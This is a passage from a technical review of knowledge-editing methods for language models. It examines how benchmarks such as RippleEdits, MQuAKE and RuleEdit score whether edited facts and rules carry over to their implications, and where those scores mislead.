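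Liu and colleagues measured how much knowledge affects this score on the zsRE control questions. Unedited Llama 3 matched 40.6% of tokens on questions where its own answer agreed with the dataset and 37.6% on the rest, so the score barely depends on whether the model can answer the question. This also complicates the HalluEditBench comparison, where Llama 2 scored 37.5% on zsRE before editing. Huang and colleagues took that evaluation setting from earlier work, and if it used teacher forcing, part of the 37.5% may not reflect prior knowledge.

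Yang and colleagues tested how much such help had inflated the reported results. They drew 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets and kept, for each model, the ones it got wrong. They corrected each error separately, starting from the original model each time. Under the usual evaluation, six editing methods applied to Llama 2 7B Chat averaged 96.8%. When the model instead received a task instruction and generated its own answer until it stopped on its own, the average was 38.5%, and individual methods ranged from 1.2% for GRACE to 61.1% for FT-M.

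Average success across three models also fell when only the evaluation changed, from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so the new questions were not the main cause. To see which part of the evaluation mattered most, Yang and colleagues changed one element at a time for 3,000 questions on Llama 3 8B. In the table, every prompt includes a task instruction. The first two columns give the share of matching tokens, and for the last two, a language model judged whether each answer was right.

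| Method | Correct tokens supplied | Model writes its own tokens | Answer judged, cut at the correct length | Answer judged, model stops itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 93.7% | 80.0% | 75.1% | 52.8% |
| ROME | 93.0% | 85.1% | 78.3% | 55.6% |
| MEMIT | 90.7% | 78.6% | 70.4% | 52.9% |
| WISE | 83.8% | 59.2% | 48.2% | 10.8% |
| GRACE | 41.2% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

For every method except GRACE, cutting the answer at the correct length made a larger difference than supplying the correct tokens, although Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing the most severe problem. Teacher forcing also reveals the correct length, so the two problems are related. The cut mattered even more without the task instruction. In that setting, FT-M's score fell from 100% to 20.2% when the model had to stop by itself.

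The models sometimes wrote harmless text after the correct answer, but not always. One repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another correctly answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st", then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Both are failures for someone using the model. But in a test of whether an edit changed a fact, endlessly repeating the right name is a different problem from giving a wrong one, so the last column probably understates how many facts changed. A tester can avoid both errors by letting the model write freely, then judging separately whether the answer is right and whether the rest is sound.

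### What counts as a match

DepEdit's exact-match score avoids the "New York City" problem but counts correct answers as wrong when they are worded differently. Liu and colleagues found that when Llama 3's answer to a zsRE question agreed with the dataset's in substance, it matched the exact wording only 0.5% of the time.

The fault matters less for the edited facts, because the model has just learned the exact string that the tester expects. In the controlled experiments by Yang and colleagues, with a task instruction and the answer cut at the correct length, FT-M scored 71.8% by exact match and 75.1% by the judge, and the two scores differed by less than one point for ROME and MEMIT. The fault matters more for implications and control questions, because the method never teaches the model how to phrase those answers.

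This may have affected the DepEdit results. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL matched only 0.1% of the specific facts, while BART, a much smaller model, matched 7.5%. GPT-2 XL probably knew at least as much but phrased its answers differently, even though Li and colleagues had first fine-tuned it on questions and answers. The consistency scores have a similar weakness, because a model that answers "NYC" before an edit and "New York City" afterwards appears to have lost a fact. Some of the 60% of unrelated answers that changed under fine-tuning could be rewordings.

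"Exact match" can mean different things. In *PropMEND*, which follows the original RippleEdits evaluation, an answer passes if the correct string appears anywhere in the question and the generated text combined. If the question contains the correct string, the model passes whatever it writes, and "not London" passes when the answer is "London". The paper therefore also uses a language model as a judge. The judge can make mistakes too, so the safest report gives both scores and a human-checked sample of the cases where they disagree.

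### Answers copied from the edit

A model can sometimes answer a question about an edit's consequences by repeating part of the edit. In PropMEND's analysis of RippleEdits, 31.9% of the test questions had an answer that appeared word for word in the edited fact. Among the questions whose answers a successful edit should affect, the share was 46% (1,373 of 2,959).

The table gives a small Llama model's scores on those 2,959 questions, split by whether the edit contains the answer. The last column averages the two groups, weighted by their number of questions, and shows how badly an overall score can mislead.

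| | Answer in the edit | Answer not in the edit | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 11.6% | 9.2% | 10.3% |
| Continued training | 76.0% | 7.8% | 39.4% |
| New fact in the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% | 29.0% |

On questions that require more than repeating the fact, putting the fact in the prompt did almost three times as well as continued training, which did worse than no edit. But the overall scores make continued training look clearly better than the prompt.

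Copying can also improve the scores for facts that should stay the same. For 165 of the questions about such facts, the answer happened to appear in the edit. MEND raised the model's score on these from 13.2% to 24.3%, while the score on the other 2,099 questions fell from 27.7% to 23.6%.

DepEdit is open to the same problem, since each implication in its printed examples shares its answer with a premise. An edit that moves Málaga to Portugal contains the new answer to the question about Picasso's country, whereas one that moves Franklin to London doesn't contain "UK". Each copy edits 20 of its 24 specific facts, so if the whole dataset is like the examples, the edits will include about five in six of the facts that hold these answers. The 2023 methods scored too low for copying to have helped them much, but a later method could get a high Upd.I largely by repeating countries from the edits.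 Reporting separate scores for implications whose answers appear in the edits and those whose answers don't would reveal this.

### Words attached to names

The negation test by Liu and colleagues (2025) suggested that some edits only link a name to a word. The full experiment covered four datasets and two models, and included a second test in which the model had to judge statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" as true or false. Each table cell gives the range over the nine locate-then-edit methods. The first two columns of results are for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

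| Dataset | New answer to the edited question | New answer after "is not" | Statement called true, Llama 3 8B | Statement called true, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6–98.4% | 66.9–76.7% | 46.1–76.5% | 27.0–37.3% |
| zsRE | 93.6–96.4% | 83.0–88.6% | 60.0–70.9% | 45.6–55.4% |
| MQuAKE | 77.9–96.7% | 52.4–64.9% | 16.3–34.2% | 11.9–74.1% |
| WikiCounterfact | 65.1–78.3% | 4.2–8.2% | 45.8–65.8% | 12.9–18.8% |

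When they reversed the experiment, with edits stating that someone's mother tongue is *not* English, the models completed the ordinary sentence with "English" in 75.6% to 86.4% of the CounterFact cases.

Such results are plausible because these methods write the edit at the last token of the subject's name. In "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not", the word "not" comes after the name, so a model that reads from left to right has the same internal state at "Darrieux" as it would without the negation. The edit therefore pushes towards "English" in both cases, and only later computation can correct for the negation.

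Liu and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent success comes from shortcuts, and that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. The WikiCounterfact results don't fit that conclusion, because the edited models gave the new answer to most of the ordinary questions and to very few of the negated ones. The negation results also lack a baseline from the unedited model, which might complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", her real mother tongue. If it often does this, part of the failure comes from how the model handles negation rather than from the edit.

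The true-or-false test has a partial check of this kind, but it is uneven. Liu and colleagues left out statements that the model called true both before and after editing, but apparently kept those that it called true before and false afterwards, which lowers the scores. But a model that learned to call everything true would score very well, because the test has no false statements. This may explain the 74.1% in the MQuAKE row. That score belongs to EMMET, which gave the new answer to only 38.2% of the edited questions, while no other method scored above 17% on the same true-or-false test.

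Even so, results from a different method and model support the central finding. Hase and colleagues edited their small model with LoRA and also found that the edit made a new fact very probable without making the model rate the same sentence as true. A fairer test would include four questions, both before and after each edit: the ordinary question, its negation, whether the new statement is true, and whether the old one is.

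### Which facts should stay the same?

Which method seems safest can depend on the choice of control questions. In the DepEdit experiments, MEMIT seemed to do less damage than fine-tuning to unrelated facts but more to related ones. A researcher who used only one kind of control would therefore have favored one method without seeing where it did more damage than the other.

Edited models most easily pass control questions about distant topics. Yang and colleagues used unrelated zsRE questions as controls and found consistently strong results after single edits. Huang and colleagues asked about the same subject, for example who the CEO of OpenAI is after an edit to its chief scientist. On Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, every method except FT-M and in-context editing left fewer than 40% of these answers unchanged. The two studies also differ in other ways, but the subject's other facts are an obvious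 place to look for damage because several methods store an edit under the subject's name.

The closer a control question is to the edit, however, the more likely its answer should change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* therefore lists by hand, for every relation, the other relations that depend on it. Changing someone's mother, for example, can also change their siblings, aunts and uncles. The dataset's control questions about the edited subject use only relations outside that list.

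The text before a control question can also affect the score. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) put the edited statement before CounterFact's usual control questions. After an edit that moved the Louvre to Rome, a small GPT-2 model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" when text about the Louvre came first. The table shows how often GPT-J still gave the correct answer a higher probability than the edit's new one.

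| | Control question alone | Edited statement placed first |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| FT-L | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

The unedited model also did worse with the extra sentence, so the prompt itself causes part of the drop. Relative to that baseline, MEMIT's loss grew from 1 point to 23 and ROME's from 4 to 30, while FT-L's grew only from 4 to 9, making FT-L the apparent winner instead of MEMIT. But FT-L's edits carry over less well to paraphrases, so some of its advantage may come from changing the model less.

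Such comparisons of two answers also miss damage that makes a third answer more probable. The Louvre edit also raised the probability of "Vatican", which a comparison between "Paris" and "Rome" doesn't detect. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore also measured how much the probabilities of all possible next tokens changed.

Even good questions about neighbouring facts can miss damage to earlier edits. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) used MEMIT to edit one, two or three facts per subject in GPT-J, keeping the total number of edits the same. Edits succeeded less often when each subject received more of them, but the score for neighbouring facts stayed the same. Those questions are about other people and places, while the damage was to other facts about the same subject.

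The cause is again the key that MEMIT computes from the subject's name. If one edit changes Franklin's city and another his profession, both use almost the same key, so the later edit partly overwrites the earlier one. Duan and colleagues confirmed that the keys for two facts about one subject were nearly identical, and that the first edit was then retained less often. CounterFact could hardly have shown this problem because it averages only 1.1 edits per subject, compared with 4.9 in the benchmark they built. To detect such losses, a tester has to ask about every earlier edit again after the last one.

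## Do later tests and other ways of updating change the result?

The first experiments with DepEdit covered two small models and three editing methods, and the edited models drew almost none of the conclusions that the edits implied. Since then, researchers have tested larger models, edited rules as well as facts, and tried update methods designed to change the consequences of an edit too. Some of the new scores are much higher, but their meaning depends on how the model received the new information and what it could already do.

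### What the tests check before the edit

Two benchmarks from 2023, RippleEdits and MQuAKE, became the usual tests of an edit's consequences. RippleEdits has six kinds of question, and an edit should change the answers to four of them. If an edit changes Franklin Roosevelt's city to London, three of these kinds cover the country his city is in, the city Eleanor Roosevelt's husband was from, and Franklin's city when the question uses another name for him. The fourth, logical generalization, covers facts that follow from the relation itself. For example, if an edit makes Ann the sister of Tom, Tom becomes Ann's brother. The answers to the other two kinds should stay the same. One kind covers different facts about the edited subject, and the other covers the answers the edit didn't change when a relation has several right answers.

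MQuAKE tests only chains of facts. It has three wordings of the final question for each case, and the usual score counts a case as passed if the model answers any one of them correctly.

The tests differ in how much they establish before the update. The table includes two later tests that are described below, Controlled RippleEdit from *PropMEND* and the 2026 benchmark by Moteu Ngoli and Kouagou.

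| Test | Does it check the other premises? | Does it check the rule before the edit? |
|---|---|---|
| DepEdit | Yes, by recording the established answers | Yes, by asking for the original implications |
| RippleEdits | In the original evaluation, but not in every later one | No |
| MQuAKE | Only if the tester scores each step | Only if the tester asks the question before editing |
| Controlled RippleEdit | Yes, with separate questions | No |
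| Logical-rules benchmark (2026) | No | No |

Newer models and methods haven't changed the basic result on RippleEdits. Dong and colleagues tested MEMIT, an improved version called MEMIT-Merge, and LoRA fine-tuning on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Scores for logical generalization ranged from 17.6% to 23.7%, and the larger model had no consistent advantage. On MQuAKE, *Leveraging Logical Rules in Knowledge Editing* (Cheng, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 2 7B Chat passed 14.3% of cases when MEMIT made the edits for one case at a time, and 0.6% when the edits for all the cases were in place at once. MQuAKE's clashing labels account for some of that drop.

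Methods that keep edits in a memory did far better. One of them, TEMPLE-MQA, reached 75.1% with GPT-3.5 when it handled one case at a time. But these methods have the model split the question into steps and look up each step in the memory, so their scores measure reasoning in writing and aren't directly comparable to the score of a model that has to answer immediately from its weights.

AlphaEdit, one of the most widely used newer editors, aims to protect old facts better than MEMIT does. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, explain how it works. Let *W* be the matrix that the edit changes, *K* the keys of facts to preserve, and *Δ* the change. AlphaEdit allows only changes for which

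*ΔK* = 0, so that (*W* + *Δ*)*K* = *WK*.

Every preserved key still retrieves the same value. Park and colleagues also restrict the new key and value. They remove from the key whatever most names have in common, such as being a proper noun, and they let the value change in only two directions, one tied to the old answer and one to the new. Both methods aim to insert one answer and disturb little else, and neither method's objective rewards the model for updating a conclusion.

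AlphaEdit often fails to teach the model the edited facts themselves, let alone what follows from them. *EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it to make 1,000 edits in a row to Llama 3 8B Instruct and let the model write its answers freely. The model gave the new answer to 18.7% of the edited zsRE questions and 61.0% of those from CounterFact. On zsRE questions whose answers should have stayed the same, its score fell from 38.6% to 6.3%. Such a model lacks many of the premises, so a low score on implications would be weak evidence about whether it learned rules.

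### Rules mined from a knowledge graph

Moteu Ngoli and Kouagou wanted to automatically generate tests of entailed facts for any subject area. They started with 1,000 questions from each of two editing datasets, MLaKE and the part of MQuAKE that covers real changes. A program picked out the names in each question and looked them up in DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia. They dropped the questions with no match, which left 831 from MLaKE and 961 from MQuAKE.

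They then collected all the DBpedia facts about the remaining names and searched them for rules with AMIE3, a program that looks for facts that tend to occur together. If 90 of 100 married people in the database have the same citizenship as their spouse, AMIE3 can propose the rule that spouses share a citizenship, with 90% confidence. For each original question, a language model received the rules involving the same relations, along with the related facts, and wrote a new question that was supposed to require the rule.

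The main example changes the citizenship of the actress Valerie Hobson from the United Kingdom to Australia. The mined rule implies that her husband should then become Australian too. But the rule describes which people tend to marry each other, so it gives no reason to think that changing one spouse's citizenship changes the other's. Hobson's second husband, John Profumo, was a British government minister. A model that still called him British after the edit would be reasoning well, but its answer would be marked wrong under this answer key. The rule about Franklin is different because a person's city determines their country by definition.

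The reported scores measure how many words the model's answer shares with the expected one. If *P* is the share of the model's words that are in the expected answer, and *R* the share of the expected words that the model gave, the score is

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The answer "the United Kingdom" scores 0.8 when the answer key has "United Kingdom". The table gives the MLaKE scores as percentages. The Knowledge Neurons method finds individual neurons tied to a fact and alters them.

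| Method | Model | Edited facts | Entailed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained fine-tuning | GPT-2 medium | 15.2 | 0.9 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | GPT-2 large | 24.6 | 0.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | GPT-2 XL | 17.2 | 0.6 |
| ROME | GPT-2 medium | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| ROME | GPT-2 large | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| Knowledge Neurons | GPT-2 XL | 1.3 | 14.3 |

The gap of up to 24 points, in the second row, is the absolute difference between a poor score and one near zero, on a model from 2019. The models learned few of the edited facts with any of these methods, so missing premises alone could explain most of the low scores in the last column.

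In the Knowledge Neurons row, the model had learned almost none of the edits, so it can't have derived the entailed facts from them. Moteu Ngoli and Kouagou take the row as a sign that the method generalizes well to related knowledge, but a simpler explanation is that many of the questions have nothing to do with the edits. One printed sample pairs the question "What is Carl Sagan's occupation?" with a rule about thumbnail images. GPT-2 XL could have answered that question before any edit. Another sample gives Cornell University as the place where Sagan studied, although he studied at the University of Chicago and taught at Cornell.

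The paper doesn't report scores for the unedited models, which would help show whether low scores come from a failure to infer or from some edits making a model's answers worse in general. If GPT-2 XL scores about 14.3 without edits, then its 0.6 after fine-tuning mostly reflects this general damage.

### Editing the rule itself

In all the tests so far, the rule stays fixed and the facts change. *RuleEdit* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2025) changes the rule instead. One of its edits sets the penalty for driving with an alcohol level between 0.20% and 0.80%, and a test question asks for the penalty at 0.56%. The question states the facts of the case, so the model doesn't have to recall a premise and only needs to know the new rule and recognize that the case falls under it.

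The benchmark has about 16,500 legal rules, 3,200 medical ones and 3,400 historical ones, with an average of 5 to 14 cases per rule. The medical rules concern classes of drugs and the substances that belong to them, and the historical ones require the model to place events in time. Language models wrote much of the material, which annotators and experts then checked. The table shows word-overlap scores for Llama 2 7B on a mixture of the three areas, after the researchers had added all the test set's rules to the model.

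| Method | Rule as edited | Rule reworded | Cases under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 85.8 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| LoRA | 10.2 | 10.4 | 11.2 |
| MEND | 10.1 | 9.2 | 10.5 |
| ROME | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Rule-Transfer Editing | 38.8 | 38.0 | 39.3 |

GRACE fetches a stored edit only when a question closely resembles the original, so it can repeat a rule but almost never applies it. ROME's scores fell as edits accumulated, from 85.9 on the rules and 95.3 on the cases after three edits to 37.7 and 45.4 after ten. Three rules are a tiny sample, and answers about penalties may share many words, but the early scores suggest that an edit to the weights can sometimes carry over to the cases under a rule, as long as later edits don't overwrite it.

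Zhou and colleagues propose Rule-Transfer Editing, which compresses each rule into a set of vectors, picks the ones relevant to a question and feeds them to the unchanged model ahead of the question, much like a prompt. The model's own weights never contain the rule. The method scored about as well on the cases as on the rules, but when the researchers removed the vectors, the score on the cases fell to 4.0. The method learned from a training set of rules and their cases, so its success shows that a model can learn to apply new rules supplied as vectors.

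Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model treats different statements of a rule as the same rule. They extended RuleEdit, a benchmark of 80 geometry rules that is separate from the 2025 benchmark of the same name, to 200 rules from mathematics and physics. Each rule has a formula, a description in words and a numerical instance. For example, one edit changes the formula for the geometric mean of two numbers from √(*ab*) to √(*a* + *b*). The description becomes "the square root of the sum of the numbers", and in the numerical instance the geometric mean of 16 and 9 becomes 5 instead of 12.

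They first traced where the model processes each form, using the same noise-and-restore procedure that led to ROME. In the two Qwen models, formulas and descriptions depended most on layers 3 to 5, and instances on layers 12 to 14. Their method, DMLE, therefore edits the formula and description together in early layers and the instance separately in middle layers. The table shows results for Qwen2-7B as percentages. Consistency means that the new rule holds across all three forms.

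| Method | Edited statement recalled | Rule applied to numbers | Consistent across forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rule in the prompt | 93.2 | 50.6 | 29.1 |
| MEMIT, one form at a time | 97.8 | 39.9 | 19.6 |
| All three forms, in the same layers | 97.2 | 50.6 | 82.5 |
| DMLE | 98.2 | 64.6 | 87.6 |

MEMIT's edits to one form of a rule rarely spread to the others. So a model can learn the sentence stating a rule without learning to calculate with it, which fact-only tests can't reveal.

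In Wang and colleagues' comparison (third row), simply editing all three forms accounts for 63 of the 68 points by which DMLE beats MEMIT on consistency, though they attribute DMLE's lead to editing each form in the right layers. A high consistency score therefore mostly reflects that the method was given all three answers. The choice of layers matters more for applying the rule to numbers, where it adds 14 points. The score on numbers is more informative, provided that the test uses numbers other than those in the edit. On LLaMA-3-8B, DMLE's recall was only 54.2% and its score on numbers was 41.2%, slightly above the 38.6% achieved by putting the rule in the prompt.

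Changing a mathematical rule also has consequences that no answer key covers. Under the edited formula, the geometric mean of 8 and 8 is √16, or 4, which is smaller than both numbers and therefore not a mean. A model that detected this inconsistency might reasonably reject the edit.

### Editing the definition of a concept

A definition works like a rule, because it determines which things fall under a word. In *RelEdit* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), each edit replaces a concept's definition with that of another concept. If "software" took on the definition of a train station, the program Microsoft Forecaster would no longer be software, but Seppu Station would. The benchmark has 452 such edits and 8,767 examples of concepts, all taken from DBpedia. The tester asks the model, yes or no, whether an example belongs to the concept and whether the concept belongs to a broader class.

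Before editing, Niu and colleagues kept only the examples that every tested model had already placed under the right concept. Many tests lack this kind of premise check, but a model that answers yes to every question passes it easily.

The same tendency can distort the results after editing, when the right answer is no for the concept's old examples and yes for the new ones. The table shows the share of right answers for edits in which both concepts belong to the same broader class.

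| Model and method | New definition recalled | Old examples rejected | New examples accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, MEND | 89.8 | 0.2 | 98.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 99.7 | 40.7 | 19.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, definition in the prompt | 89.4 | 6.9 | 38.5 |
| Mistral 7B, ROME | 96.5 | 10.6 | 78.3 |
| Mistral 7B, definition in the prompt | 90.2 | 0.4 | 94.3 |
| Mistral 7B, MICE | 93.1 | 6.2 | 95.5 |

A model that gives the same answer to everything scores 0% in one of the last two columns and 100% in the other, for a sum of 100. Random guessing gives the same sum on average, and perfect updating would give 200. In this setting, MICE was the only method to exceed 100, on three of the four models and by at most about 15 points. The high acceptance scores for Mistral and GPT2-XL are therefore weak evidence that the models used the new definitions, and may come largely from a tendency to answer yes.

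MICE, the method Niu and colleagues propose, stores the edited definitions in a memory. It has the model identify the concepts in a question, replaces any definition that conflicts with the memory, and then gives the model the question again, preceded by the corrected definitions. Even with the right definition in the prompt, Mistral accepted nearly all the old examples. It may have taken "software" in its ordinary sense, as many people would if told that the word now meant something else.

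### Putting the new fact in the prompt

Controlled RippleEdit lets researchers directly compare different ways of supplying the same facts. Each item is a short story about an invented person or company. One says that Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and later lived in China. In the test, the model must name the currency of the country where he was born, which requires combining the story with something it already knows. Separate questions, such as what the currency of the United States is, check whether the model has that knowledge.

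The model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, got 91% of those separate questions right before any edit. The researchers had trained it on 500 question-answer pairs to make sure it had this knowledge. The table shows the percentage of combined questions it answered correctly. "Familiar" means that the real entities, such as countries, or the relations asked about had appeared in the training of *PropMEND*'s editor, and "new" means that they had not.

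| Method | Both familiar | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| Continued training on the story | 12.0 | 9.6 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| MEMIT | 16.0 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| Story in the prompt | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |
| *PropMEND* | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |

Putting the story in the prompt raised the score from 8% to 63% without changing any weights. The model must therefore already have been able to make this kind of inference, so a missing rule can't explain why continued training and MEMIT failed. With the story in its prompt, the model answered 86% of the separate questions correctly, so missing premises explain at most about 14 of the 37 points by which it fell short of 100%.

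Prompting is less impressive on RippleEdits, where *PropMEND* matched its score of 22.4% on questions whose answer doesn't appear in the edit. Many of those questions concern obscure people. For example, a model that doesn't know who Keir Starmer's siblings are can't name the prime minister's siblings, however well it has learned that he was elected.

Supplying the other premise in the prompt also helps. After editing Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT-Merge, Dong and colleagues placed the intermediate facts before the question. This raised the score from 33.2% to 68.4% on questions that chain the edited fact with another. However, these facts often contain the answer, so the model may only have had to pick it out.

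An update made through the prompt, such as the story about Jacobson, leaves the model unchanged once the prompt is removed. Prompting can therefore show that a model knows how to apply a rule, but not that a stored fact has changed.

### Working out the consequences and editing them in

Chaining made the right answers available on DepEdit by applying the rule outside the model. Two later methods also automate the search for rules.

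The first is RULE-KE, Cheng and colleagues' method, which mines rules from Wikidata with AMIE3. When an edit arrives, it selects rules whose premises involve a relation similar to the edited one and weights each by how reliable it seems. It then fills in the rest of the chain from the stored edits, or asks a language model if they don't contain the answer. For example, if Tom's employer changes from Amazon to Twitter, RULE-KE applies the rule that a company's owner is the boss of its staff and adds a further edit making Elon Musk Tom's new boss.

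They also built RKE-EVAL, a test for such cases based on 17 rules with two premises each. The table gives accuracy in per cent when the edits for only one case are applied at a time.

| Method | Model | MQuAKE, alone | MQuAKE, with RULE-KE | RKE-EVAL, alone | RKE-EVAL, with RULE-KE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Llama 2 7B Chat | 7.4 | 9.4 | 11.4 | 22.0 |
| MEMIT | Llama 2 7B Chat | 14.3 | 18.7 | 15.1 | 29.1 |
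| PokeMQA | Llama 2 7B | 39.1 | 51.2 | 19.8 | 42.2 |
| TEMPLE-MQA | GPT-3.5 | 75.1 | 80.7 | 37.3 | 65.2 |

The largest gain Cheng and colleagues report, 112.9%, is a relative increase, from 19.8% to 42.2%. The gains are smaller on MQuAKE, whose questions spell out the chain of relations, than on RKE-EVAL, where a question such as "Who is the boss of Tom?" leaves the chain unstated.

At the best setting, RULE-KE's extra edits make the memory almost four times as large, which makes it harder to find the right entry. Accuracy also fell slightly on questions that no edit affected. Rules are less reliable when they have to be applied in reverse. For example, reversing a rule about nationality may require a list of every American, which the program can't produce. Some rules are themselves doubtful, such as one in the paper's illustrations that infers where people grew up from where they were born.

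ChainEdit screens its rules more carefully. Dong and colleagues use a language model to narrow 3,120 candidate rules to about 180. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this screening raised logical generalization to 60.0%, from 53.0% with the same number of rules chosen only by frequency. Some rules still allow more than one update. If an edit makes two people siblings, they should have the same father, but the rule doesn't determine which person's father to use. ChainEdit lists both possibilities and leaves the choice to the user or another program.

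The results on RippleEdits show what this kind of success consists of. The table gives scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in per cent.

| Method | Logical generalization | Chained questions |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 18.6 | 34.3 |
| MEMIT with ChainEdit | 58.7 | 37.4 |
| MEMIT-Merge | 19.3 | 33.2 |
| MEMIT-Merge with ChainEdit | 61.5 | 39.5 |
| LoRA | 23.7 | 41.7 |
| LoRA with ChainEdit | 65.7 | 51.0 |

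ChainEdit raised scores on logical generalization by about 40 points, but on chained questions by only 3 to 9. The logical generalization questions ask for facts that the rules can produce and ChainEdit can store directly, while chained questions usually ask for a combination that no edit has stored. If the extra edits had taught the model to draw conclusions, both scores should have risen substantially. The model seems instead to have gained more separate facts, which it still has trouble combining.

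ChainEdit is good enough for many practical purposes. Where the model knew the intermediate facts, it raised MEMIT-Merge's logical generalization from 19.5% to 71.0%. It also helped in larger batches. With 100 edits at once on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the score was 52.1% with ChainEdit and 21.9% without it. But the number of edits grows with the number of rules, and Dong and colleagues warn that it could grow exponentially.

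Niu and colleagues tried a smaller version of the same idea with concepts. They used MEMIT to edit in each new definition along with three or five statements about which examples belonged to the concept. The model then classified examples better, especially when the old and new definitions came from different broad classes, but it got slightly worse at judging whether two concepts shared a broader class.

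### Training an editor to spread the change

*PropMEND* trains its editor on examples of an edit's consequences, but when making an edit, the editor receives only the new fact. For example, Adam Jacobson is new to the editor, and its input doesn't include the fact that his country of birth uses the dollar. Its 64.0% on familiar material is therefore more impressive than a similar score from a method that edits every answer into the model.

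Still, the editor may be supplying that answer itself. Its training data repeated the same countries and relations many times, so it could have learned to attach "dollar", "English" and "Washington" to the new person whenever an edit mentions the United States. The edited model would then retrieve a stored answer without combining any facts. The results fit this explanation: the score drops by almost half when either the entities or the relations are new, while the score for a story in the prompt hardly changes. They don't prove it, since an editor that had learned to make facts usable only for certain relations might show the same pattern.

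On RippleEdits questions whose answers should not change and do not appear in the edit, the small Llama model scored 27.7% before editing and 35.4% after *PropMEND*. An edit about one fact can't supply the answer to an unrelated question, so the editor must have learned something else from its training set, such as common answers or the answer style the benchmark expects. This may also explain some of the rise from 9.2% to 22.4% on questions about the edit's consequences. Making an unrelated or meaningless edit with the same editor would show how much of the rise it explains.

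### Practising the new answer

EtCon adds a second round of training after the edit. In the first stage, the model writes its own reasoning for a question, and the researchers replace its final answer with the new one. Ordinary training on this edited text then changes only some of the feed-forward layers. Limiting how far each step can move the probabilities protects the model's other abilities. In the second stage, the model answers the question several times in its own words. Reinforcement learning then favours the attempts that score best on a mixture of accuracy, format, brevity and agreement between the reasoning and the answer.

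The second stage also works after other editing methods. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B Instruct correctly answered the edited zsRE questions when it wrote freely.

| First step | Without the second stage | With the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| FT-M | 16.6% | 62.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 18.7% | 50.4% |

The first row is a useful control because reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers that the model already gives occasionally, and an unedited model almost never gives the new one. After an edit, the model apparently gives the new answer often enough for the training to work. Many edits that seem to fail in free writing must therefore have left some trace in the weights. So in a test like DepEdit, a model may answer a premise question wrongly even though it has some record of the premise.

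However, the second stage doesn't undo the damage to answers that should stay the same. AlphaEdit's score on zsRE questions testing this was 6.3% before the second stage and 5.4% after it. The complete EtCon procedure did much better on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model got 69.4% of the edited facts right, and its score on questions whose answers should stay the same fell from 28.5% to 24.4%.

These scores measure performance on the edited facts, which are the answers the training rewards. Practice could make implications easier to derive, since it makes the premises more reliable and trains the model to reason before it answers. A higher score on implications could therefore mean that the model stored the new fact in a more usable form, or just that it became better at writing out the steps.

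### Training on synthetic documents

Another approach is to generate many documents that treat the new fact as true and continue training the model on them. For Franklin's move, these might include a biography, a local history of London and an article on British politicians. Ordinary training text also presents facts in many wordings and next to related facts. According to *PropMEND*, such methods have improved the spread of new knowledge, but they require a large amount of generated text for each fact.

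Training on documents that mention Franklin's new city together with its country should improve the result. Balesni and colleagues' models could combine two new facts if both had appeared in the same training document, but not if they had learned them separately.

The generated documents may also state the conclusion being tested. A language model asked to write about a Franklin from London will probably call him British somewhere, and the trained model can then recall "UK" without deriving it. The benefit can also be narrow. In Karmim and colleagues' results, text that combined facts about some people hardly helped with anyone else. To distinguish recall from derivation, a researcher would have to search the generated documents for each test answer and separately score the implications that none of them states. Otherwise, a high score could reflect either one, as it could with ChainEdit,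 where the consequences were edited in on purpose.
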